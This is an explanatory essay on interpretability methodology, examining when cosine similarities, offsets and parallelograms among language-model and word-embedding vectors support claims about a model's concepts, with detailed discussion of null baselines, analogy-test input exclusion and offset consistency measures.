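# When Geometric Regularities in Representations Justify Claims About a Model's Concepts

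## What geometric claims say about a model's concepts

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and revises those lists through a series of processing steps called layers to predict the next token. Each list is a vector, which can be treated as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers use the distances and angles between vectors to infer which concepts a model has and how it relates them. Linguists did the same with simpler word vectors in the 2010s, and found that some striking patterns came from the scoring rule, from how common the words were, or from how the categories happened to be arranged in the space. The newer findings need to be checked for the same problems.

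In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vectors for joy and sadness pointed in partly opposite directions. The claim that the model treats joy and sadness as opposites goes one step further than this result.

The claim that a model treats joy and sadness as opposites needs more support than the angle between their vectors. The vectors have to represent joy and sadness rather than some other difference between the texts they came from. They also have to be more opposed than the method alone would make them, since subtracting an average over all emotions forces some pairs to point apart. And "treats them as opposites" has to describe something the model does, for instance that signs of joy make its later layers less likely to produce text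 about sadness. Sofroniew and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from the geometry. They expected a simple embedding model to show similar structure on the same stories, and they treated the result as a sanity check. Their evidence that emotion concepts matter to the model comes from experiments that change its internal states.

### Vectors, directions and features

A representation is the vector a model has for a word, token or text at a given layer. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan", but has different vectors in the two phrases a few layers later. Static word embeddings, such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), give each word one vector for every context, learned from which words occur near each other.

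Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8). It is 0 for perpendicular vectors, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, such as (3, 4) and (−3, −4). An offset is the difference between the vectors of two related words, such as Paris minus France. If Rome minus Italy gives nearly the same offset, the four word vectors roughly form a parallelogram, and the offset looks like a direction for "capital of".

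A concept vector is the mean activation (the numbers at some layer) on texts about a concept, minus the mean on other texts. For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, then subtracted the mean over all emotions from each emotion's average. This subtraction, called centring, removes what all the vectors have in common.

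Unlike concept vectors, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require someone to choose the concept first. Researchers train this second network to approximate each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with almost all the coefficients f at zero. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, list the method's assumptions: the network computes features of its input, each feature has one direction, features combine by addition, and few are active at once. An SAE feature is one dictionary direction together with the inputs on which it is active. An activation can lie partly along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the Matterhorn would score high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak".

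The dictionary can have more entries than the space has dimensions because a model can store extra features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder to compress 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. The overlaps reflected which words appeared together in the text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear near each other in Wikipedia, and their directions overlapped so that the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other.

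Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to see whether the output changes. In the best-known case, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues found an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it shifted the model's output towards the bridge (described in Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

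### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues stated in 2022 as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The idea comes from word-embedding arithmetic. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that king minus queen was close to man minus woman, as if one gender direction separated both pairs. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, already fails in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, where the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover.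 Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one feature, one model, one layer and one dataset. That seems right, and it rules out the common practice of citing the general hypothesis as grounds for trusting a particular direction.

### Three claims that one picture may support

A plot in which the vectors for joy and sadness point in different directions could be evidence that information about these emotions can be read from the vectors, that the arrangement of the vectors mirrors relations between the concepts, or that the model computes with that arrangement. Neuroscientists and philosophers draw similar distinctions. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways researchers talk about representations into three levels: states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable form, and states that the system uses.

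The least demanding claim is that some information can be read from a model's representations. The usual evidence is a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) describes as a classifier that learns to predict some linguistic property from those representations. For linear probes, Lee and colleagues define a property y as linearly represented at a layer, over a dataset, if there are weights W and a constant b for which W·h(x) + b predicts y(x) with an expected error within a stated tolerance, where h(x) is the activation on input x. Whether a property meets this definition can depend on how the researcher defines y. Probes on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white, but 99% at telling the player's own stones from the opponent's. None of this depends on the angles between concept vectors, since a probe can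 separate joyful texts from sad ones whether the vectors for the two concepts have a cosine of −0.5 or +0.5.

To show that the arrangement mirrors relations between concepts, a researcher needs a record of those relations that does not come from the vectors, such as psychologists' ratings or a map. The distances or angles then have to agree with that record better than some mundane explanation would predict. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two main axes of their emotion vectors with human ratings of 45 emotions and found correlations of 0.81 with pleasantness and 0.66 with intensity. This is decent evidence of mirroring, but it does not show that the mirroring requires a large language model, as they acknowledge in their remark about simple embeddings.

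Mathematics allows a stricter test because its concepts have exact relations. For example, every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built concept vectors for 97 mathematical structures in four open models. The vectors reflected how close two structures are in the network of definitions, but so did simple statistics of the words in the same texts. The vectors did not reflect which structure includes which. The expected direction came out in 54–59% of pairs, and every confidence interval included 50%, the rate expected by chance. Yet a probe on two of the models ranked true statements of the form "x is a c" above near misses about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger. So a model can represent a relation in a form that a probe can read, even when its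 concept vectors, at least as researchers usually build them, do not reflect that relation.

Claims about mirroring, unlike claims about readable information, also depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. Replacing every point (x, y) with (x + y, y) leaves the first vector unchanged but turns the second into (1, 1), which raises the cosine to 0.71. This loses no information, and any linear probe that worked before works again once its weights change to match. Centring changes cosines too. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) build on this dependence on coordinates. They split the hypothesis into a family of claims (a feature as an offset, as something a probe can read, as a term in a sum) and observe that none of them requires angles, although the usual evidence consists of cosines.

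The attention mechanism of a transformer, the standard design for language models, compares tokens through dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. The angles among the queries are arbitrary, because multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose can change those angles without changing any output. Common ways of encoding word position restrict the choice of matrix but still allow the angles to change. The same multiplication does not affect the residual stream, the main channel between layers, from which Sofroniew and colleagues took their emotion vectors.

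Testing whether a model computes with its geometry requires an intervention because, as Baker and colleagues stress, information can be easy to read out and still have no effect on anything downstream. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a component represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the component can get the property wrong. Harding imagines a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the stored part of speech to noun should make the model accept the sentence.

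Steering experiments can show that a vector influences what a model writes. When Sofroniew and colleagues added their "blissful" vector to descriptions of activities, the model's preference for those activities rose by 212 points on the Elo scale, a rating computed from pairwise choices. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. But adding one vector at a time doesn't show whether the angle between two vectors affects the model's behavior. Testing that requires changing the angle, or checking whether adding the joy vector suppresses sadness by the amount the angle predicts.

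### Null baselines

Each of these claims depends on a measurement, which means little without something to compare it with. A null baseline is the value the measurement takes after researchers remove the relation under test, for instance by shuffling the labels.

The simplest baseline for a cosine is the cosine between two random directions. Let x and y be independent random unit vectors in n dimensions, with every direction equally likely. If we rotate the coordinates so that y lies along the first axis, the cosine is x₁, the first coordinate of x. Each value of x₁ is as likely as its negative, so the mean is 0. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of x₁² is 1/n and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√n. For n = 768, a common size for small models, the standard deviation is 0.036, which *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers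 to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses as its baseline. For n = 4,096, it is 1/64, or about 0.016.

For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one pair in a billion would reach it. Such a cosine rules out that the two vectors are independent draws from a space with no preferred directions, but hardly anyone supposes that about a trained network. If every vector in a set has a tenth of its squared length along one common direction and is otherwise random, every pair has a cosine of about 0.1, whatever the words mean. If the vectors vary in only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation for unrelated pairs is 1/√100, or 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 is ordinary.

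Real models have such preferred directions, and some are unrelated to meaning. Li and colleagues found that word length was the main axis of variation for a set of words in the earliest activations of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. The offsets Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern matched poorly because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

A better baseline keeps such nuisances and removes only the relation of interest. Gangloff asked whether the concept vector for an emotion lines up with the direction that most strongly makes the model write that emotion's name. The average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09 in two models, compared with about 0.017 and 0.014 for unrelated directions. The names of other emotions were a more informative baseline, because they share whatever all emotion words have in common. Among 12 candidates, the correct name had the highest cosine about three-quarters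 of the time, compared with one time in 12 by chance. A cosine of 0.06 can therefore be specific to a concept, even though one as large as 0.1 can arise by accident from the geometry of the space.

| Comparison | What it removes | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | All structure | The vectors are not independent and evenly spread |
| Shuffled labels or pairs | The link between vectors and concepts | The labels matter, though perhaps through length, topic or frequency |
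| Same network with random weights | Everything the network learned | Training contributed to the pattern |
| Word counts from the same texts | The network | The network adds something to the vocabulary |

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from each layer of BERT, a 2018 Google model. At every layer, they beat random guessing by a wide margin. But when the test was repeated on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model differed significantly from the copies, although the later layers showed a trend toward a difference. This is probably because even an untrained network gives each word its own vector, so an average over a review preserves some information about which words it contained, and a word like "awful" or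 "superb" is often enough to identify the sentiment. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, the middle layers did beat the random copies, but by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guessed the most common label.

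## Word analogy tests and the exclusion of input words

Much of the early evidence that relations between concepts appear as directions came from one test. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) asked which word is to "small" as "biggest" is to "big". They subtracted the vector of "big" from that of "biggest", added the vector of "small", and looked for the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result, which was "smallest" when the vectors were good enough.

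Write a and a* for the vectors of two related words (big, biggest), b for the vector of a third word (small), and b* for the vector of the correct answer (smallest). The test is then

answer = the word x for which cos(x, a* − a + b) is highest.

If the offsets a* − a and b* − b were identical, the target point a* − a + b would be exactly b*. Real offsets differ, so the target doesn't match any word exactly, and the test takes the nearest word.

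Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, covering 14 relations such as capitals, currencies, plurals and comparatives. They made about 2,500 of these questions by combining pairs from a list of 68 American cities and their states. Only the exact expected word counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong. Their best model answered 65.6% correctly. A random guess from the model's vocabulary would almost never be right, so the score looked like strong evidence for consistent offsets between word vectors.

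However, the paper adds in a parenthesis that "we discard the input question words during this search". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) mentions the same rule, also in a parenthesis. Under this rule, the words for a, a* and b can never be the answer, even if one of them is the nearest word to the target.

A two-dimensional example shows how much can depend on this rule. Let a = (0.6, 0.8), a* = (0.7, 0.7), b = (1, 0) and b* = (0.95, 0.3), and let the vocabulary contain one other word, at (0, 1). The offset a* − a is (0.1, −0.1), so the target b + a* − a is (1.1, −0.1).

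| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| b | (1, 0) | 0.996 |
| b* | (0.95, 0.3) | 0.922 |
| a* | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.640 |
| a | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.525 |
| Other word | (0, 1) | −0.091 |

The nearest word is b, so the formula taken literally gives a wrong answer. When the input words are excluded, the test returns b* and counts a success. But the offset from b to b* is (−0.05, 0.3), and its cosine with the other pair's offset, (0.1, −0.1), is −0.81. The two pairs differ in nearly opposite directions, and the test returns b* only because it lies close to b. In a real vocabulary, b* would have to be nearer than hundreds of thousands of other words, but this can happen because a noun's nearest neighbor is often its own plural.

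### Scores without the exclusion

*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) checked how often this happens. Linzen trained word2vec on a large web corpus plus English Wikipedia and ran the 14 relations with and without the exclusion. Without it, the answer was b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%. All other words, including the correct ones, made up the remaining 2%.

Three later studies found large drops with other vectors or other questions. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations and about 98,000 questions. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) and *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) used the original questions, known as the Google set.

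| Study | Vectors and questions | Accuracy with exclusion | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe, BATS | 26.1% | 6.0% |
| Schluter | GloVe, Google set | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| Nissim and colleagues | word2vec, Google set | 74% | 21% |

When Schluter's tests returned an input word, it was b, the correct answer's partner, 99% of the time. The exclusion also changed how the vectors ranked. With it, the GloVe vectors scored 46% at 50 dimensions, 63% at 100 and 72% at 300. Without it, the scores were 30%, 33% and 19%, which put the 300-dimensional vectors last.

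### Why the starting word wins

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already rewritten the formula in a way that makes this less surprising. If all word vectors have length 1, the cosine between x and the target is (x·a* − x·a + x·b) / ‖a* − a + b‖. The denominator is the same for every candidate x, so the test ranks words by

cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b).

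They named the method 3CosAdd after this sum. It favors words that are similar to a* and b and dissimilar to a, but it does not require x − b to point the same way as a* − a. One large term can also decide the outcome. When they used word2vec vectors to complete the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to x", the method returned Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq was slightly more similar to England than Mosul was (0.153 against 0.130), as a country should be, but Mosul was much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631).

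Levy and Goldberg also tried a method that uses direction alone, choosing the x for which cos(x − b, a* − a) is highest. It scored 14.5% on the Google set, compared with 62.7% for 3CosAdd, so most successes on the standard test depend on nearness as well as direction. The direction can still be meaningful despite the low score. They point out that for "man is to woman as king is to", a search by direction alone is likely to find something feminine but not necessarily royal.

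Rogers et al. and Schluter suggested that b is the word closest to the target because the offsets are tiny, so adding one hardly moves the target away from b. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed that this explanation is wrong. In the word2vec vectors they examined, a typical offset was about as long as a word vector. Even so, b and b* can be close neighbors. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are exactly one unit apart, and where most pairs of words have much lower cosines, 0.5 can be enough to make them neighbors.

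What keeps b ahead, according to Fournier and colleagues, is that the offsets are not parallel enough. For vectors of length 1, b* beats b when (b + a* − a)·(b* − b) is positive. Since b·(b* − b) = cos(b, b*) − 1, this means

(a* − a)·(b* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b*).

The right-hand side is half the squared length of b* − b. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition requires a cosine above 0.5 between them, which means an angle below 60 degrees. Fournier and colleagues measured cosines that were mostly positive but small. The literal test is therefore strict, and failing it doesn't show that a relation has no common direction. They argue that the vectors contain regularities which this test measures badly, and propose comparing the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs instead.

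### Linzen's baselines

A score obtained with the input words excluded can still be informative if it is compared with the scores of other methods. Linzen ran several other rules on the same test, with the same exclusion, to see how many questions could be answered correctly without the offset.

| Rule | The answer is the word nearest to | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| ADD (the standard test) | a* − a + b | Some mix of nearness and matching offsets |
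| ONLY-B | b | b* is the nearest neighbor of b |
| IGNORE-A | a* + b | b* is similar to both a* and b |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) | b* is close enough to b to win from the wrong side |

He compared three word2vec spaces that differed only in their training context window, which was two, five or ten words on each side. In the five-word space, the standard test averaged 0.60 over the 14 relations, compared with about 0.31 for IGNORE-A and about 0.24 for ONLY-B. The standard test beat the baselines on every relation, so the offset contributed something.

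Baseline scores varied widely between relations. For plurals, ONLY-B scored 0.70 without using the example pair, and ADD-OPPOSITE, which moves in the wrong direction, still scored 0.45. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that singular and plural forms are close together. The baselines did poorly on superlatives (easy, easiest), so success there is much better evidence that the offset matters.

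Comparing scores with the baselines also changed the ranking of the three spaces. The two-word space had the lowest standard score, 0.53, compared with 0.60 and 0.58 for the others. But it beat ONLY-B by the largest margin, 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the five-word space and 0.33 for the ten-word space. Linzen concluded that the two-word space had the most evidence for consistent offsets, despite its low score. These scores are averages, and the differences between spaces varied widely by relation. The two-word space was better than the ten-word space at turning "decrease" into "decreases" (0.70 against 0.44) and worse at matching American cities to states (0.42 against 0.68).

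As another check, Linzen reversed each question, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to" becomes "debugging is to debug as screaming is to". Both versions rely on the same two offsets, whose difference is e = (a* − a) − (b* − b). The forward target is b* + e and the reversed target is b − e, so both targets miss their correct words by the same distance. If accuracy changes, the cause must be how other words are arranged around the two answers.

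Reversing the analogies lowered accuracy by 0.11 on average. For common capitals, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.53 when the question went from country to capital instead of capital to country. For American cities, reversal lowered it from 0.69 to 0.17. The result for cities is less informative because the reversed question has several reasonable answers. Given Illinois, Chicago and California, Los Angeles is as good an answer as Sacramento. This doesn't explain the drop for capitals, since countries have only one. Across the 14 relations, the change in the standard score correlated at 0.72 with the change in the score for ONLY-B, a rule that doesn't use the offset.

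### How much the offset adds

Rogers and colleagues sorted their questions by the cosine between b and b*. With GloVe vectors, accuracy was 1.3% when that cosine was below 0.1, about 30% when it was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. Part of this trend may arise because inflected forms of a word tend to be close together and may also have more regular offsets than, say, synonyms. But the test hardly ever succeeds on distant pairs, so at best it tests offsets between words that are already close together.

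Even for a simple relation, the result depended on the example pair. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten pairs, and only apply–reapply worked. Tell–retell gave "betrothed", acquire–reacquire gave "fiancée", and several others gave "marries" or "marrying".

The information about the relation may still be present. Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, which trains a classifier on many examples of the right kind of answer (sister, wife, woman) and looks for a word that both fits the class and is close to b. It scored 44.3% on BATS with the exclusion and 44.7% without it. Like any probe, the classifier can recognize female words even if the offset differs between male–female pairs.

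Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured both contributions in bits. Identifying one word among 400,000 equally likely words takes 18.6 bits. On the Google set, knowing that the answer is near b supplied about 15.3 bits, and the offset supplied about 1.8 more. The offset added only 0.5 bits for plurals but 5.1 for superlatives, which agrees with Linzen's results. For the BATS relations between word meanings, such as synonyms and antonyms, adding the offset made guesses worse.

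Even 1.8 bits can matter, because each bit doubles the accuracy. For world capitals, 1.6 bits raised it from 27.5% to 81%. Montalvão's accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so these figures are not directly comparable with Linzen's. The offset can help a lot in picking the right word from the few that are left, even though it does little to narrow down the whole vocabulary.

Plots of parallel lines don't settle the question. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues published a plot with lines running from countries to their capitals. They used principal component analysis to project the word vectors onto the two directions along which they vary most. Schluter objects that if the countries form one cluster and the capitals another, this kind of projection will usually show roughly parallel lines between them. The lines would look much the same if France were joined to Beijing and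 China to Paris.

### Do people exclude the given words too?

Linzen argues that building the exclusion of input words into the solver makes its success harder to interpret as evidence about the geometry. The usual defense of the exclusion is that a person would do the same, since nobody who understands the question "man is to king as woman is to" would answer "king". Linzen grants this in a footnote, but the argument still seems right. A person rejects "king" because they understand what kind of answer the question calls for, and the test was supposed to find out whether the vectors contain that information. If a programmer supplies it, a correct answer doesn't show that the vectors contain it.

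People also don't follow the rule when one of the given words is the correct answer. Snow is to white as sugar is to white, and the past tense of "split" is "split". Excluding the given words makes such questions impossible to answer correctly. Rogers and colleagues use this to explain a drop in accuracy in their results. Accuracy rose with the similarity between a* and b*, reaching about 60% for cosines between 0.6 and 0.8, but fell to 10% for cosines above 0.9, where the two were often the same word.

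Excluding the input words is a sensible heuristic, with a few known failures, for a program that only needs to guess words. It is acceptable in a study that draws conclusions about geometry only if the study also reports the ONLY-B score under the same rule.

### "Man is to doctor as woman is to"

The exclusion had its most public consequences in the study of social bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) generated analogies from word vectors and asked crowd workers which ones were stereotypes. The instructions gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype and "King : man :: Queen : woman" as an appropriate analogy.

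Nissim and colleagues pointed out that the standard code excludes the input words, so it could never have completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. They changed the code to allow the input words and reran the well-known examples on the Google News vectors.

| Question | With exclusion | Without |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
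| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

These results undermine the original examples as evidence of bias, but they aren't evidence that the vectors are unbiased. Linzen got b back 93% of the time regardless of the question, so we would expect "doctor" whether or not the vectors are biased. Nissim and colleagues say plainly that word embeddings encode human biases, and cite work that measured them by other means. They argue that the analogy test is a poor way to find those biases, and may have exaggerated some while missing others.

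Bolukbasi and colleagues also designed their own formula, which searches for pairs of words whose offset is parallel to the one between "man" and "woman". It needs less input from the researcher, but a word paired with itself has no offset and scores zero, so "doctor" is effectively excluded as an answer here too. The formula also has two settings, the size of the vocabulary and the maximum distance between the paired words. When Nissim and colleagues varied them, the formula paired "doctor" with "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "nurse midwife" or "woman". The original settings gave "midwife". They could not have given "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency, because Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only the 50,000 most frequent words.

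Choosing which answers to report made the tests even less reliable, because someone who reads far enough down the list of nearest words can find support for almost any hypothesis. Manzini and colleagues published three versions of a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias in word vectors. In the first, they meant to ask what is to "caucasian" as "criminal" is to "black", but accidentally swapped the two groups. They still found an answer, "police", that seemed to confirm the bias they expected. For the later versions, Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the reported answers and recorded each one's position in the list. Some were near the top, but "warzone", the reported completion of "christian is to familial as muslim is to", was at position 7,172 on average.

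### The same choices in language models

Researchers face the same choices when they look up a vector's nearest neighbors inside a language model. Suppose someone has concept vectors for 171 emotions, adds the offset from "annoyed" to "furious" to the vector for "sad", and finds that the nearest candidate is "heartbroken". If the candidates exclude "sad", this result may show only that "heartbroken" was already the closest emotion to "sad", not that the offset is a direction for intensity. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by keeping "sad" in the list and reporting its rank, or at least reporting its nearest neighbor before adding the offset.

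The rest of the candidate list also affects the score. The direction-only method that scored 14.5% when any word could be the answer beat 3CosAdd by 44.8% to 38.5% in another of Levy and Goldberg's tests. The candidates in that test were a few dozen word pairs that already had roughly the right relation, so the method no longer needed nearness to find them. A short list can make a test more specific, as Gangloff's list of 12 emotion names did, or make it easy, if only one candidate is of the right type, and readers need to see the list to tell which.

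Lists of the top k neighbors allow the kind of selection that Nissim and colleagues criticized. In the tests by Rogers and colleagues, accepting the correct word anywhere in the top 15, instead of only in first place, raised the accuracy of 3CosAdd from 26.1% to 54.2%. Either threshold is acceptable, but the researcher has to choose one before looking at the results and then print all k neighbors, including those that don't fit the researcher's interpretation.

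The same comparison is needed for SAE features. If the directions for Paris minus France plus Japan give a vector nearest to a feature for Tokyo, the figure should also show which other feature is nearest to Japan alone. If that is Tokyo too, the arithmetic has added nothing. Another easy check is to subtract the offset instead of adding it. If Tokyo still comes first, the example provides little evidence of a direction for capitals.

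## Comparing matched word pairs with shuffled pairs

A relation can fail the literal analogy test and still have a common direction, so we need a different test for that direction. Fournier and colleagues split the analogy score into parts, then measured how large the relevant part was when they paired the words wrongly. Their results support part of the 2013 claim about word vectors and undermine another part.

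### What goes into an analogy score

Write o_a for the offset a* − a (from "big" to "biggest") and o_b for the offset b* − b (from "small" to "smallest"). Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is the dot product of the target, b + o_a, with b*. Because b* = b + o_b, the score expands to

(b + o_a)·b* = b·b* + o_a·b* = b·b* + o_a·o_b + o_a·b.

The term b·b* is the within-pair similarity, which measures how close "small" is to "smallest". The term o_a·o_b is the offset similarity, which the analogy test was meant to measure. The term o_a·b doesn't contain the answer, so it adds the same amount to every candidate.

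In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, where the two pairs differed in nearly opposite directions, the three terms are 0.95, −0.035 and 0.1. Nearness accounts for almost the whole score, and the offset similarity slightly lowers it. In real word vectors, offset similarities are positive but small, and for almost every relation they are smaller than the within-pair similarity. A small positive offset similarity could still reflect a real regularity, but to find out we need to know how large it would be without one.

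### Concentration and consistency

The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs in one relation. For N pairs, with each offset o_i scaled to length 1,

concentration = (sum of o_i·o_j over all i ≠ j) / (N(N − 1)).

The score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. But Schluter's objection to the plots of parallel lines also applies to this score. Separate clusters of countries and capitals are enough to raise it, even if each country is paired with the wrong capital.

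Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the end words within each relation, so that every country got a wrong capital. This removes only the link between each country and its own capital. The start words are still countries and the end words are still capitals, so any parallelism that comes from the difference between the two categories remains.

For example, suppose each country's vector is the sum of a part common to all countries and a part specific to that nation, and its capital's vector is the sum of a part common to all capitals and the same national part. Suppose also that the national parts, and the shift from the common country part to the common capital part, all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every matched offset then equals the shift, so any two have a cosine of 1. The offset from France to Beijing is the shift plus the Chinese part minus the French part,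 so its squared length is 3. Two such mismatched offsets with no nation in common have a dot product of 1 and therefore a cosine of 1/3. In this space, the categories alone would therefore produce a concentration of about one third, and only the excess over that is evidence that the vectors encode which capital goes with which country.

The pairing consistency score measures that excess. It is the probability that a random cosine between two true offsets is higher than a random cosine between two shuffled ones (the area under the ROC curve), averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that true offsets are no more parallel to each other than shuffled ones are, and a score of 1 means that any two true offsets are more parallel than any two shuffled ones.

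The table shows results for word2vec on BATS, averaged over the relations of each type. Inflection covers pairs like walk–walked, derivation covers pairs like happy–happiness, encyclopedic relations include capitals and animal sounds, and lexicographic relations include synonyms and antonyms. Mismatched categories combine the start words of one relation with the end words of another of the same type, such as countries with animal sounds.

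| | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, end words shuffled | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, mismatched categories | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Concentration, random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Consistency, real pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

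Pairs with random words at both ends had a concentration of 0.000 and a consistency of 0.500. Against that baseline, each of the four types of relation seems to have its own direction. But shuffling the end words lowers the concentration of inflection by more than 60% and that of encyclopedic relations by only 14%. Mismatched encyclopedic categories are even more concentrated than the real relations, probably because the mismatched categories lie further apart. Random words paired with the encyclopedic end words also score slightly higher than the real pairs, so a tight cluster at one end is enough to produce this much parallelism.

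So these vectors encode grammatical relations as directions. The offsets are only loosely aligned, since a cosine of 0.295 is an angle of about 73 degrees. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes them as closer to orthogonal than to parallel, though more parallel than those of unmatched pairs. For encyclopedic relations, the common direction mostly separates two categories. These results are averages over several relations, so country–capital could be better or worse than the rest. Still, parallel arrows from countries to capitals are weak evidence that the vectors encode "capital of".

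The result is strongest for inflectional relations, which are the least conceptual. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that anyone who has seen "try, trying" can complete the made-up verb "zoop" with "zooping" without knowing what it means. A consistent direction for inflection shows that the vectors separate grammatical form from the rest of the word, but it gives little evidence about how they arrange meanings.

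The choice of measure also changes which vectors score best. Numberbatch, which combines word vectors with a hand-built knowledge graph, scored 36.0% on the standard inflection questions, compared with 68.6% for word2vec, but its consistency was higher (0.924 against 0.851). Fournier and colleagues also tested the input vectors of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, before any layer had processed them. BERT's vectors had a consistency of 0.821 for inflection and 0.569 for encyclopedic relations, compared with 0.651 and 0.513 for GPT-2's.

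### Average offsets don't depend on the pairing

Researchers who study language models often average the offsets of many word pairs and treat the result as the vector for the relation. Shuffling the pairs can't change this average, because it equals the mean vector of the end words minus the mean vector of the start words. The average country-to-capital offset would be the same if the capitals were shuffled so that every country had the wrong one, so it contains no information about which capital belongs to which country.

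An average direction also tends to look more representative than it is, because each pair helped to determine it. For N offsets of length 1, Fournier and colleagues show that the mean cosine with their own average direction is

√(1/N + (N − 1)/N × concentration).

With 50 pairs, this value is 0.14 even when the concentration is zero. It is 0.43 at the shuffled concentration of 0.170 and only slightly higher, 0.46, at the encyclopedic average of 0.198, though 0.46 may look like decent agreement on its own.

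Pairing consistency also can't fully separate a common shift from the closeness of matched words. Shuffling leaves the sum of the offsets unchanged, so it barely affects the average dot product between unscaled offsets and mostly makes the offsets longer. Matched offsets are more parallel largely because matched words are closer together, which makes the common shift a bigger share of each offset. Consistency therefore isn't independent of within-pair similarity, and Fournier and colleagues found that relations with more of one had more of the other. A high consistency score requires both a shift common to all the pairs and partners that are closer to each other than to other pairs' words, which is a reasonable definition of a parallelogram.

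### The search for parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b

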